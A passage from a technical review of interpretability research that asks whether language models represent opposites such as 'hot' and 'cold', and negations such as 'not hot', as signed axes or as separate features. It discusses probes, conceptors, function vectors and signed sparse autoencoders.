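Matched sentences can also show how negation changes an activation. On a signed axis u, the activation for "hot" includes the term a u, with a positive, and "not" might shift the activation by −k a u. If k is between 0 and 1, the concept becomes weaker. If k is 1, "not hot" is neutral, and if k is 2, a becomes −a, which makes "not hot" the mirror image of "hot" on that axis. These shifts all have the same direction and differ only in length. The shift for "tall" would have a different direction, along the axis for height.

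Alternatively, "not" might leave the concept unchanged and add a marker m, which later layers could use to compute the phrase's meaning. The shift would then be m for every adjective. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by computing the shift for several adjectives and comparing the directions. The table assumes that temperature and height have perpendicular directions.

| What "not" does | Cosine of the shifts for "hot" and "cold" | Cosine of the shifts for "hot" and "tall" |
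|---|---|---|
| Moves the state along a signed axis | −1 | 0 |
| Erases a one-sided feature | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces a one-sided feature with its opposite | −1 | 0 |
| Adds a shared marker | 1 | 1 |

The test is good at detecting a marker, but it doesn't distinguish a model that places "hot" and "cold" on one signed axis from a model that turns off "hot" and turns on "cold". Distinguishing those two still requires the neutral baseline.

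A model could also both add a marker and move the state along an axis. If "hot" and "cold" are equally far from neutral, their shifts would then be m − k a u and m + k a u. If the two parts of each shift are also perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the shifts is 0, as it would be if "not" erased a one-sided feature. A researcher can tell these cases apart by averaging the two shifts, which cancels the movement along the axis and leaves m, and then doing the same for "tall" and "short". The averages for temperature and height match if "not" adds a marker, but differ if it erases features, because one is then made of the "hot" and "cold" features and the other of the "tall" and "short" features.

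Adding any word changes the later activations, so "The soup is not hot" should be compared with a sentence of the same length, such as "The soup is now hot". Even then, a shift shared by negated sentences might reflect only the presence of the word "not". If the shift represents denial, "It is false that the soup is hot" should produce it too.

### What a successful probe proves

High accuracy alone proves little, because a linear probe in a large space can fit arbitrary labels. Gemma-2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so a linear probe can separate any 2,049 points in general position, whatever their labels. Testing the probe on new sentences only partly solves this, because if the same twenty adjectives recur, the probe can memorise that "scalding" belongs on one side and "icy" on the other.

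John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

and trust a probe more if the difference is large. The check isn't perfect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a random model, which means that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

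When the property is a difference between two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a second control, which is the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets. If word counts alone distinguish the hot sentences from the neutral ones, separating them by the model's activations adds no evidence. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that layer and position.

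Negation raises a subtler problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out which side of the scale a phrase conveys, and trains a probe to group "hot" with "not cold" and "cold" with "not hot". Each phrase has two simple properties:

| Phrase | Contains "hot"? | Contains "not"? | Side of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 0 | warm |
| not cold | 0 | 1 | warm |
| cold | 0 | 0 | cool |
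| not hot | 1 | 1 | cool |

A phrase is on the warm side when exactly one of the two properties holds, which is an *exclusive or* (XOR). (This grouping treats "not hot" as cool, which is its strengthened meaning, not its logical one.) No linear formula in the two properties can compute XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset c, the scores of "hot" and "not cold" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of "cold" and "not hot". Because the two sums are equal, the scores can't be positive for both warm phrases and negative for both cool ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports the same limit for combined scores of simple probes in two small models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, where XOR needed a quadratic formula.

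A linear probe's success on the full activation therefore suggests that the model computed the combination for itself, but Sam Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) gives a reason for caution. Marks took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". The probe was almost always right, even though nobody would expect a model to need this combination. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75 per cent that a simple "either or both" rule achieves, so its success depends on something the model acquired in training.

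It isn't clear how general this is. One commenter tried a similar combination on another model with Amazon reviews and got no higher than 75 per cent. Another suggested that the combinations are a side effect. If a model represents "Alice" slightly differently whenever "not" is present, a probe can pick up the difference. But a third commenter pointed out that a model may have to combine other properties with "not" to capture the word's effect.

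For the question about "not hot", a probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a probe for a pointless combination such as Marks's. If both probes are nearly perfect, the researcher can compare how far apart they place the classes. This might help because, in the toy model in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a linear probe can read both a plain feature and an XOR, but the XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Training methods that penalise large weights will tend to find the plain feature first. A model that relies on the temperature a phrase conveys might represent that temperature as strongly as a plain feature, whereas it should represent an accidental combination only weakly.

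A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false answers in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

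Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Changing some of their middle-layer activations altered the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

### How close to −1 is close enough?

Even if hot and cold are exact opposites in a model, their directions won't have a cosine of exactly −1 when estimated from text. Zhao and colleagues measured how much such estimates vary with the data. For each of 16 concepts, they drew 1,000 samples from the same pool of 10,000 descriptions and trained a probe on each. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, two probes for the same concept typically had a cosine between 0.8 and 0.9 at the next-to-last layer. The samples overlapped, so probes trained on separate texts would probably agree less.

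This sets a *noise ceiling*, a limit on how strong any measured relation can be. If the errors in two estimates are independent of each other and perpendicular to the true directions, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ is the typical cosine between two estimates of the first direction, and r₂ the same for the second. With both at 0.85, exact opposites would have a measured cosine of about −0.85. A measured −0.4 would correspond to a true value of about −0.47, which is well short of opposition.

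The errors in the two directions aren't independent if the researcher subtracts the same neutral average from both hot and cold. Any error in that average enters both directions in the same way and pushes the cosine upwards, making opposites look less opposed than they are. Using half of the neutral sentences for hot and the other half for cold avoids this.

Researchers often compare the cosine between two concept vectors with what random vectors would give, but that standard is too lenient. Pairs of concepts with no special relation are a fairer comparison. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that cosines between concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 dimensions, averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.28. That standard deviation is about twenty times what random vectors would produce. A cosine of −0.3 between hot and cold would therefore be far outside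 chance for random vectors but unremarkable for two concepts in that model.

### A five-condition experiment

An experiment that could separate the views needs all five kinds of text, in wording as similar as English allows:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept present | The soup is now hot. |
| Opposite | The soup is now cold. |
| Neutral case | The soup is now lukewarm. / The soup's temperature is now unknown. |
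| Negation | The soup is not hot. |
| Absence (does not come up) | The soup is now free. |

The researcher would read the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in every sentence and comes after all the relevant words. Sentences such as "The number is now odd" could cover the other sense of absence, where temperature doesn't apply, and their results would be worth reporting separately. A sentence about soup might score as warm even if it never mentions temperature, because people usually serve soup hot, so the test should also include sentences about beer and other things people expect to be cold.

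The main baseline would be the average over sentences that leave the temperature open, with one half of them used for hot and the other half for cold. Repeating the calculation with lukewarm sentences and then unrelated text as the baseline would show how much the result depends on the baseline. If the model encodes temperature on a signed axis, the cosine between the hot and cold directions, measured from the main baseline, should be close to the negative of the noise ceiling. If hot and cold are separate features, the cosine should fall within the usual range for other pairs of concepts. Many results could fall between these two, which would mean that hot and cold are partly opposed.

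The experiment also needs pairs that exclude each other without being opposites, such as tomato soup and onion soup. If these pairs look just as opposed as opposites do when measured from "The soup's flavour is now unknown", the method is only detecting that two things are alternatives. Adding "not cold", "not tall" and "not short" to the list would allow the test for a shared marker.

The researcher could check that the directions don't just reflect memorised words and topics by estimating them from sentences about food and drink that use "hot" and "cold", then testing them on sentences about weather and machinery that use "scalding" and "icy". The researcher must also choose the layer using only the food and drink sentences, because choosing the layer that works best on the test sentences would mean they no longer provide an independent test.

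The last step is a causal check. The researcher gives the model a sentence that leaves the temperature open, subtracts the direction for "hot" from the model's activations, and looks at how the model continues. If the model uses a signed axis, "cold" should become more probable compared with "lukewarm" and with words unrelated to temperature. If it uses separate features for "hot" and "cold", there is no reason to expect this. Subtracting a random direction of the same length, and in another run the direction for a different concept, would show how much any disturbance changes the output. The continuation also has to remain coherent English.

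Removing the direction from the model's activations on a sentence about hot soup is a useful additional test, but it can't prove that the model needs that direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) raises this objection to single-direction ablation in its subtitle. A newly trained probe may also still find the concept in what remains. The output measure has to allow more than two answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that the model and the probe shared, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They scored only the choice between those two words, so a model left with no basis for choosing would still have been counted as answering one or the other.

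## Where do opposite words and attitudes lie relative to each other?

Language models give similar vectors to antonyms, words with opposite meanings such as "hot" and "cold", because antonyms appear in the same contexts. Diera and Scherp note, for example, that "happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day". A system that learns what words mean from the words around them will therefore place opposites close together, a result known as the antonym paradox.

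### How small the difference is

Write s for the average of the vectors for "hot" and "cold", and d for half their difference, so that hot = s + d and cold = s − d. If the two vectors are equally long, then

cos(hot, cold) = (|s|² − |d|²) / (|s|² + |d|²)

If the vectors for "hot" and "cold" have equal length, they point in opposite directions only when they have no shared component. At a cosine of 0.7, the shared component makes up 85 per cent of each vector's squared length, and the difference between the two words is in the other 15 per cent.

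A cosine similarity of 0.7 between opposite words is realistic. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) examined static vectors, which a model assigns to words before any layer processes the text, in 11 small models, including BERT and GPT-2. Korun sorted each model's vocabulary into 40 clusters and looked up 231 pairs of antonyms. Pairs in the same cluster had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75, while pairs in different clusters had similarities of 0.40 to 0.50.

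Some of this similarity is unrelated to temperature. The average cosine between any two words in BERT-base is about 0.42 because all the vectors have a component in common. The same-cluster figure is also high partly because clustering groups words that are close together. Subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary would remove the common component, but "hot" and "cold" would still share whatever marks them as temperature words.

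Korun also looked for a polarity axis, a line along which a cluster's antonyms differ most, in clusters with at least two pairs of antonyms. Each model had 3 to 11 such clusters out of 40. In those clusters, the words spread along this line over a distance about equal to the cluster's radius. But two unrelated words from the same cluster are also roughly that far apart along the line through them, so the result can't count as evidence for an axis without a comparison with random pairs.

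### Is there a direction for being opposites?

Hot and cold may lie on one axis, and tall and short on another, without a single direction marking all pairs of opposites. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, looked for a shared pattern in difference vectors, such as cold minus hot. The pairs came from the Stuttgart dataset, a large collection of antonyms and synonyms. The vectors came from five models: the pre-transformer models word2vec and GloVe, BERT, and two OpenAI embedding models. Luisto also shuffled the words to make control pairs.

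A linear rule can't separate antonym pairs from synonym pairs well using their difference vectors, however the word vectors are arranged. Reversing a pair changes its difference vector from D to −D, so the scores for the two orders, w · D + c and −w · D + c, add up to 2c. If c is positive, the rule must label at least one order "antonym", even for synonyms. If c is negative, it must label at least one order "synonym", even for antonyms. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair in both orders, accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent. On words not used in training, Luisto's linear classifiers were right 47 to 52 per cent of the time, while a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, was right 63 to 85 per cent of the time.

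Luisto's main finding is a "swirl" that appears when UMAP plots the difference vectors, with antonyms, synonyms and the shuffled pairs in separate bands. UMAP is a method that projects high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The swirl appeared with all the models and many settings, but it vanished when UMAP compared vectors by cosine instead of straight-line distance. Two other projection methods didn't produce it either, although one of the OpenAI models did show distinct shapes in those projections.

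Luisto has no explanation for the swirl. One possibility is that related words differ less than shuffled ones, and the picture mostly reflects this difference in vector length, which cosine ignores. In any case, UMAP doesn't preserve angles, so two bands on opposite sides of the page may not point in opposite directions in the original space. The swirl is therefore weak evidence about where hot and cold lie relative to each other.

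### After the model has read both words

Static vectors don't capture how the model processes a sentence. Diera and Scherp put each pair of words into sentences such as "A and B are connected", averaged the activations over the sentence, and trained a probe to choose among their four relations and "unrelated". Random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time, and no word appeared in both the training and test pairs.

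| Model | Antonyms, average over layers | Antonyms, best layer | Synonyms, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 65% | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-2 | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 98% | 74% |

Antonymy was the easiest relation for the probe to detect in every model. But in the middle layers, the cosines between the words' activations hardly distinguished antonyms from synonyms. These results are compatible because a probe can use a small part of an activation that barely affects the cosine. Spelling may also have helped the probe, since WordNet's antonyms include pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy".

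Diera and Scherp place the signal in the middle layers, but their evidence is weak. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer, and this average would fall in the middle even if the probe were equally accurate at every layer. For antonyms, accuracy at the best layer was only three to seven points above the average across layers, which suggests that the information is spread fairly evenly.

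In Llama, inserting the dictionary entries for antonymy into unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as antonyms by 79 percentage points, and removing them from real antonyms caused 62 per cent of those pairs to lose the label. In GPT-2, the effects were 3 percentage points and 13 per cent. The absence in the unrelated pairs is of the relation of being opposites, not of a concept such as heat, so the study can't show where "lukewarm" would lie.

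### Words between the two ends

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing neutral cases. Using Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, they built 32 axes, such as soft to hard, each by averaging the differences between the words in ten antonym pairs. They then scored 360 ordinary words on every axis and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the axis. In the earlier *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) had found similar agreement in static vectors.

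Scores along these axes are therefore graded, and words that people place further towards one end tend to score further that way in the model. This fits a signed axis and a pair of one-sided features equally well. A correlation also stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so it doesn't show where zero is. The middle of the human rating scale is ambiguous too. Someone who puts "city" in the middle of the scale from soft to hard may think that cities are moderately hard, which is a neutral case, or that the question makes no sense, which is absence.

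The axes also overlap. If all 32 were at right angles, the first three principal components would explain about 9 per cent of their variation. They explained more than 45 per cent in the small model and more than 33 per cent in the large one, and the first component closely matched the contrast between good and bad. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word along one axis, its ratings on the others changed too, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. A word could therefore score as "warm" because it is pleasant, even if temperature doesn't apply to it.

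Their steering test doesn't separate absence from opposition, because the model had to choose between two antonyms, with no neutral answer. They also reversed the sign of the subtraction effects before averaging, so the average doesn't show whether adding and subtracting an axis work equally well.

### Conceptors and their NOT

A difference in means reduces each end of a scale to one point. A *conceptor* instead describes the region that a set of activations fills. Let R be the average of x xᵀ over the activations x, a matrix that records how strongly they extend in each direction. The conceptor is

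C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and α, the aperture, sets how generous the description is. Along each main direction of R, with average squared size σ, the conceptor multiplies an activation by

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

With α = 10, a conceptor multiplies a direction of size 1 by about 0.99, one of size 0.01 by 0.5, and one of size 0.0001 by about 0.01. Conceptors are called soft projections because they can shrink a direction partially, whereas an ordinary projection keeps or deletes each direction completely.

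NOT C is I − C, so if C scales a direction by γ, NOT C scales it by 1 − γ. It therefore preserves the directions in which the concept's activations are small. This is the concept's complement, not its opposite. If the activations for "hot" and "cold" were exact reverses of each other, they would have the same conceptor, because (−x)(−x)ᵀ = x xᵀ. NOT "hot" would then suppress coldness as much as heat.

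Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues applied conceptors to sentiment, political leaning and depressive language, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each. They contrasted depressive language with healthy language, which is arguably a condition and its absence more than a pair of opposites. They compared the ten main directions of two sets of activations by their average squared cosine, which is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The two ends of a concept overlapped by about 0.50 to 0.67, while sentiment overlapped with political leaning by only 0.19 and with depressive language by 0.34. Opposite attitudes therefore show the same antonym paradox as opposite words. Because squaring removes the sign, the overlap doesn't show whether the two ends point in opposite directions.

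Deleting the ten main directions of positive text would, on average, also delete half to two thirds of each main direction of negative text. Applying NOT to one end of the scale should therefore also damage the other end. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained each conceptor on both ends together and used NOT only between different concepts.

In those tests, Gemma-2-2B answered 300 multiple-choice questions per pair of concepts. Each question had one answer that expressed both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one neutral answer. "Sentiment and not politics" raised the probability of the sentiment-only answer from 0.27 to 0.33. The probability of the politics-only answer changed little, while that of the neutral answer fell from 0.20 to 0.12. NOT had a larger effect on attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, whose overlap was about 0.50. "Abortion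 and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. AND had a modest effect for both pairs, raising the probability of the answer that expressed both concepts by 0.05 or 0.06.

In the sentiment experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of direction. Adding the positive mean minus the negative mean to Gemma-2-2B strengthened the positive tone on 64 per cent of positive prompts, but strengthened the negative tone on only 16 per cent of negative ones. Reversing the vector changed these figures to 21 and 72 per cent. The conceptor, trained on both ends, gave 76 and 48 per cent, so it strengthened the existing tone on most positive prompts but not on most negative ones. On 500 new prompts per concept, it moved sentiment in the intended direction 68 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-2B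 and 72 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, more often than either additive method. For politics and depression, the figures were between 53 and 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that would mean no effect.

One experiment did include neutral cases within the same subject, with a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and two neutral answers to each political question. The conceptor cut the neutral share from 8 per cent to zero and raised the left-wing share from 70 to 84 per cent. When the prompt also described the model as a Republican, the left-wing and right-wing shares both rose and the neutral share again fell to zero. This suggests that the conceptor represents politics as a subject at least as much as either side of it, although the results come from the best settings found in a search. It may also represent the particular sentences used to build it. With α = 10, the sentiment conceptor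 kept the equivalent of about 196 directions in Gemma-2-2B, close to the maximum of 200 that its 200 sentences could span.

### Finding an opposite as an operation

A model might compute that "cold" is the opposite of "hot" without storing the two words as reverses of each other. Producing the right answer therefore doesn't show that the model moves along an axis from one word to the other.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated a trigger for producing antonyms in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They showed the model lists of words with their antonyms and recorded the output of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They then summed the average outputs of the ten heads that mattered most across many such tasks. Adding this sum, called a *function vector*, to an unrelated prompt made the model produce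 antonyms. When the prompt gave a word followed by "means", GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 55 per cent with it.

The vector can't work by shifting "hot" to "cold" directly. If a fixed vector t did that for both words, then

hot + t = cold and cold + t = hot, so 2t = 0

and t would do nothing. Reflecting an activation x across the neutral point, x − 2(x · u)u, would work in both directions on a signed axis u. But the model would have to choose the axis for temperature in one case and for height in another. It could also switch between separate features, or look up each pair from memory. Producing antonyms is therefore compatible with all the geometries in dispute.

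Todd and colleagues also found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in late layers, which suggests that later layers carry out the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reached a similar conclusion with 12 tasks, including antonyms, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf's vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8. When Nadaf used the model's own output step to convert the vectors into words, the words were incoherent, even for vectors that steered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vectors act as instructions rather than point towards answers. However, the conversion works poorly in early layers, so the incoherence is weaker evidence than Todd and colleagues' late-layer result.

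The trigger also depends on how the question is posed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for antonymy and six other relations from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. A different set of attention heads responded to the relation more consistently across formats and languages. The sum of their outputs, which the researchers call a concept vector, steered the models more weakly but more consistently. It could strengthen the task when the prompt already contained examples, but couldn't start it by itself.

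The notion of an opposite is loose. For the test word "salty", the function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B, "fresh" by 16, "bland" by 6 and "uns", presumably the start of "unsalted", by 2. "Sweet" describes another taste, "bland" a lack of taste, and "unsalted" only a lack of salt.

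## Do learned feature dictionaries use one signed feature or two?

The experiments on antonyms started from pairs of words or attitudes that a researcher had chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without such a list, but the usual kinds don't allow negative coefficients, so they can never learn a signed axis. This means they aren't a neutral way to find out whether a model has one signed axis for temperature or separate features for hot and cold.

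### Why the coefficients can't be negative

A sparse autoencoder computes a raw score u for every dictionary entry and then sets most of the scores to zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, analyse three common rules for doing this:

- ReLU subtracts a threshold from u and replaces the result with zero if it is negative.
- JumpReLU keeps u if it reaches a positive threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.
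- TopK keeps the k largest scores, except that any negative ones among them become zero.

Zhu and colleagues show that sparsity alone doesn't require this ban on negative values. Suppose that each nonzero coefficient costs λ, and that replacing the score u with a coefficient z costs (u − z)²/2. Keeping u then costs λ and dropping it costs u²/2, so it pays to keep u whenever

|u| > √(2λ)

This rule treats scores of 3 and −3 alike. It becomes JumpReLU only if we also require that z can't be negative. ReLU and TopK combine the same requirement with a preference for few or small coefficients.

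If a model has a signed axis for temperature, a dictionary entry that points towards "hot" can't represent cold soup. The autoencoder can learn a second entry that points towards "cold", or its reconstruction can omit coldness. Alternatively, b, the fixed vector to which the autoencoder adds its entries, can be at the cold end of the axis. Cold soup then has a coefficient of 0, lukewarm soup 1 and hot soup 2, so one entry covers the whole scale.

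### When two entries are better than one

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out which arrangement is best for data that vary along a single line. The theory assumes an autoencoder that pays for its reconstruction error and for the total size of its coefficients. If the second cost is small, the reconstruction is almost perfect and each coefficient is the distance from b to the data point, so the best b minimises

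average of |x − b|

The median minimises this average. If more than half of the data are at one extreme, the median is there too, and one entry can reach everything else. Otherwise the median is somewhere in the middle, and the autoencoder needs two entries that point in opposite directions.

Suppose that 98 per cent of tokens are unrelated to temperature and are at 0, while 1 per cent are at +1 (hot) and 1 per cent are at −1 (cold). With b at 0, the average coefficient is 0.02. With b at the cold end, it is 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1, fifty times as large. A non-negative dictionary should therefore split this axis into two features, even though the model has only one axis.

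Dorrell uses the theory to explain an observation by Sun and colleagues from 2025. In dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2, they found entries that were active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, which suggests that each pair was a single signed quantity that the dictionary had cut in half. The theory also accounts for the upper limit of 50 per cent, since at most half of the data can be on either side of a median. (The match is not exact, because the proof assumes a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and Sun and colleagues used rules such as TopK.)

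These pairs are good evidence that models contain some signed quantities. But few texts discuss temperature, so a quantity active on a tenth or more of all tokens is unlikely to be temperature or any other ordinary subject.

### Should the entries for "hot" and "cold" be opposed?

One test for a signed axis is to find the entry that is active on hot things and the entry that is active on cold things, and check whether the cosine between their decoder vectors (the directions the autoencoder adds up) is near −1. Another of Dorrell's results shows why this test can miss a signed axis.

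Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain two distinct entries if one is active only when the other is. For example, it will have one entry for labradors and another for other dogs, each including whatever dogs have in common, rather than one for all dogs and another for labradors. Likewise, it will have separate entries for "hot" and for other temperatures, rather than one for "temperature" and another for "hot".

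In the earlier toy model with a signed axis, hot soup is at (1, 1) and cold soup is at (1, −1), where the first number marks temperature as the subject. Unrelated text is at (0, 0), and b will be there too because most text is unrelated. A dictionary could represent hot soup with one entry for the subject and another for heat, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry along (1, 1) reduces the penalty to √2, about 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty therefore has one entry along (1, 1) for hot and one along (1, −1) for cold, and the cosine between them is 0.

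A dictionary can have perpendicular entries for "hot" and "cold" even if the model represents them as opposite ends of one signed axis. Both entries also encode their shared subject, temperature, which hides the opposition, as it does when unrelated text is the baseline. A researcher could correct for this by multiplying each decoder vector by its typical coefficient and subtracting the position of text about temperature that doesn't indicate hot or cold. Without that correction, a low cosine between antonym entries is not evidence against a signed axis.

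### What happens to the negative part of a steering vector

Non-negative dictionaries also cause problems when used to interpret a difference in means. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that had a corrigible answer and one that did not, and passed the resulting vector through a ready-made sparse autoencoder.

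Any such vector has negative coefficients, even if every feature in the model is one-sided. In the direction from cold to hot, a negative coefficient for "cold" means only that the feature was more active in the cold texts, not that its activation was ever negative.

Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts. The autoencoder gives these features a coefficient of zero, which makes them look irrelevant. Features unrelated to corrigibility would also split about evenly, so the figure doesn't show that half of the features matter.

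It can also give a misleading positive result. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. But its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine −0.82), so moving away from feature 14004 is almost the same as moving towards feature 3517. The autoencoder therefore assigned the vector feature 3517, which wrongly suggests that the vector represents a concept that was rarely active on either set of prompts.

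Mayne and colleagues found another problem when they gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros. Its most active feature had a coefficient of 89, compared with 95 for the same feature on the real steering vector. The autoencoder was trained on activations, which all share certain components, and subtracting one mean from another removes those components. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients, which would avoid both problems, but they had not yet tested this.

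### Dictionaries that allow a sign

Zhu and colleagues' alternative to TopK keeps the scores with the largest absolute values and leaves their signs alone:

AbsTopK(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2 and scores of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.4, TopK returns 3, 0, 1 and 0, while AbsTopK returns 3, −2.5, 0 and 0.

They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and compared them on six tasks from a standard test suite at two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied for best in one and lost seven. It had the best score in all eight comparisons on a task that includes removing gender from a classifier meant to predict a person's profession. At layer 18 of Qwen3, AbsTopK closed 35 per cent of the gap between the biased classifier and an ideal one, compared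 with 26 per cent for TopK and 28 per cent for JumpReLU.

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues steered Qwen3 and Gemma 2 towards safer answers to harmful requests. On a 100-point scale, AbsTopK scored within one point of difference in means, a method that requires labelled examples.

This success doesn't show that the models' concepts have two sides. An AbsTopK dictionary with 10,000 entries is equivalent to a TopK dictionary with 20,000 entries in opposite pairs. It therefore has twice as many directions as a TopK dictionary with 10,000 entries, which could improve its reconstructions even if every concept were one-sided.

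The only direct evidence for two-sided concepts is one example. Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and found a dictionary entry with positive coefficients for "man" and negative ones for "woman". They don't report how many entries behave like this. The pairs also didn't include a neutral word such as "person", so it's unclear whether a coefficient of zero on this entry represents anything.

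### Half as many entries

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested signed coefficients more thoroughly. Each entry in their dictionary has a gate score. Its coefficient is positive if the score is above δ, negative if it is below −δ, and zero otherwise. A separate formula sets the size of the coefficient, so the pressure to keep few entries active doesn't also shrink the coefficients of the active ones.

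If a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, a non-negative dictionary of width H needs one entry per feature, while a signed one needs only

H (1 − p/2)

Wieciech and colleagues compared signed dictionaries of 16,384 entries with non-negative ones of 32,768, at three sites in each of two open models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 entries active per token, the proportion of variance explained by the signed dictionaries was between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher than that explained by the non-negative ones. The signed dictionaries' share of "dead" entries, which are never active, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

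Under the formula, halving a dictionary's width without loss would require every feature to have an opposite. But the larger dictionaries had many unused entries. At one site in Pythia-1B, 74 per cent of the entries were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use. A dictionary of 16,384 entries could have held all of these without pairing any opposites.

Wieciech and colleagues then checked what the positive and negative sides of an entry meant. They sampled 150 entries that could be active with either sign and collected 12 passages for each side. Two language models, which weren't told which method had produced the passages, described each side and judged how the two were related. The models agreed on 135 entries and found a coherent opposition in 2 of them (1.5 per cent). One of these 2 had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other.

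| Source of the two sets of passages | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware entry | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK entry | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite entries in a non-negative dictionary | 63% |
| Two entries paired at random | 65% |

Entries with opposite directions were no more likely to have related meanings than entries paired at random, whichever method produced the entries. However, the judges agreed only moderately, and they recognised a relation just 75 per cent of the time when both sets of passages came from the same side of one entry. They could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36 per cent of the signed entries.

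The audit checked whether features with opposite directions had opposite meanings, so it doesn't rule out that antonyms have opposite directions. If a dictionary had thousands of opposed pairs and only a few dozen were antonyms, a sample of 150 pairs would contain very few antonyms.

Wieciech and colleagues raised and lowered each coefficient while the model ran and compared the effects on next-token probabilities, using a score that is 1 if the two effects are mirror images. Sign-aware entries averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because changes either way mostly disrupted the model in similar ways. An entry can therefore have opposite effects at its two ends even when the passages at those ends have no recognisable relation.

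### Ignoring the sign

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, take a different approach to opposite directions. In the simplest version of their autoencoder, the score of an activation x for an entry w is

z = (w · x)²

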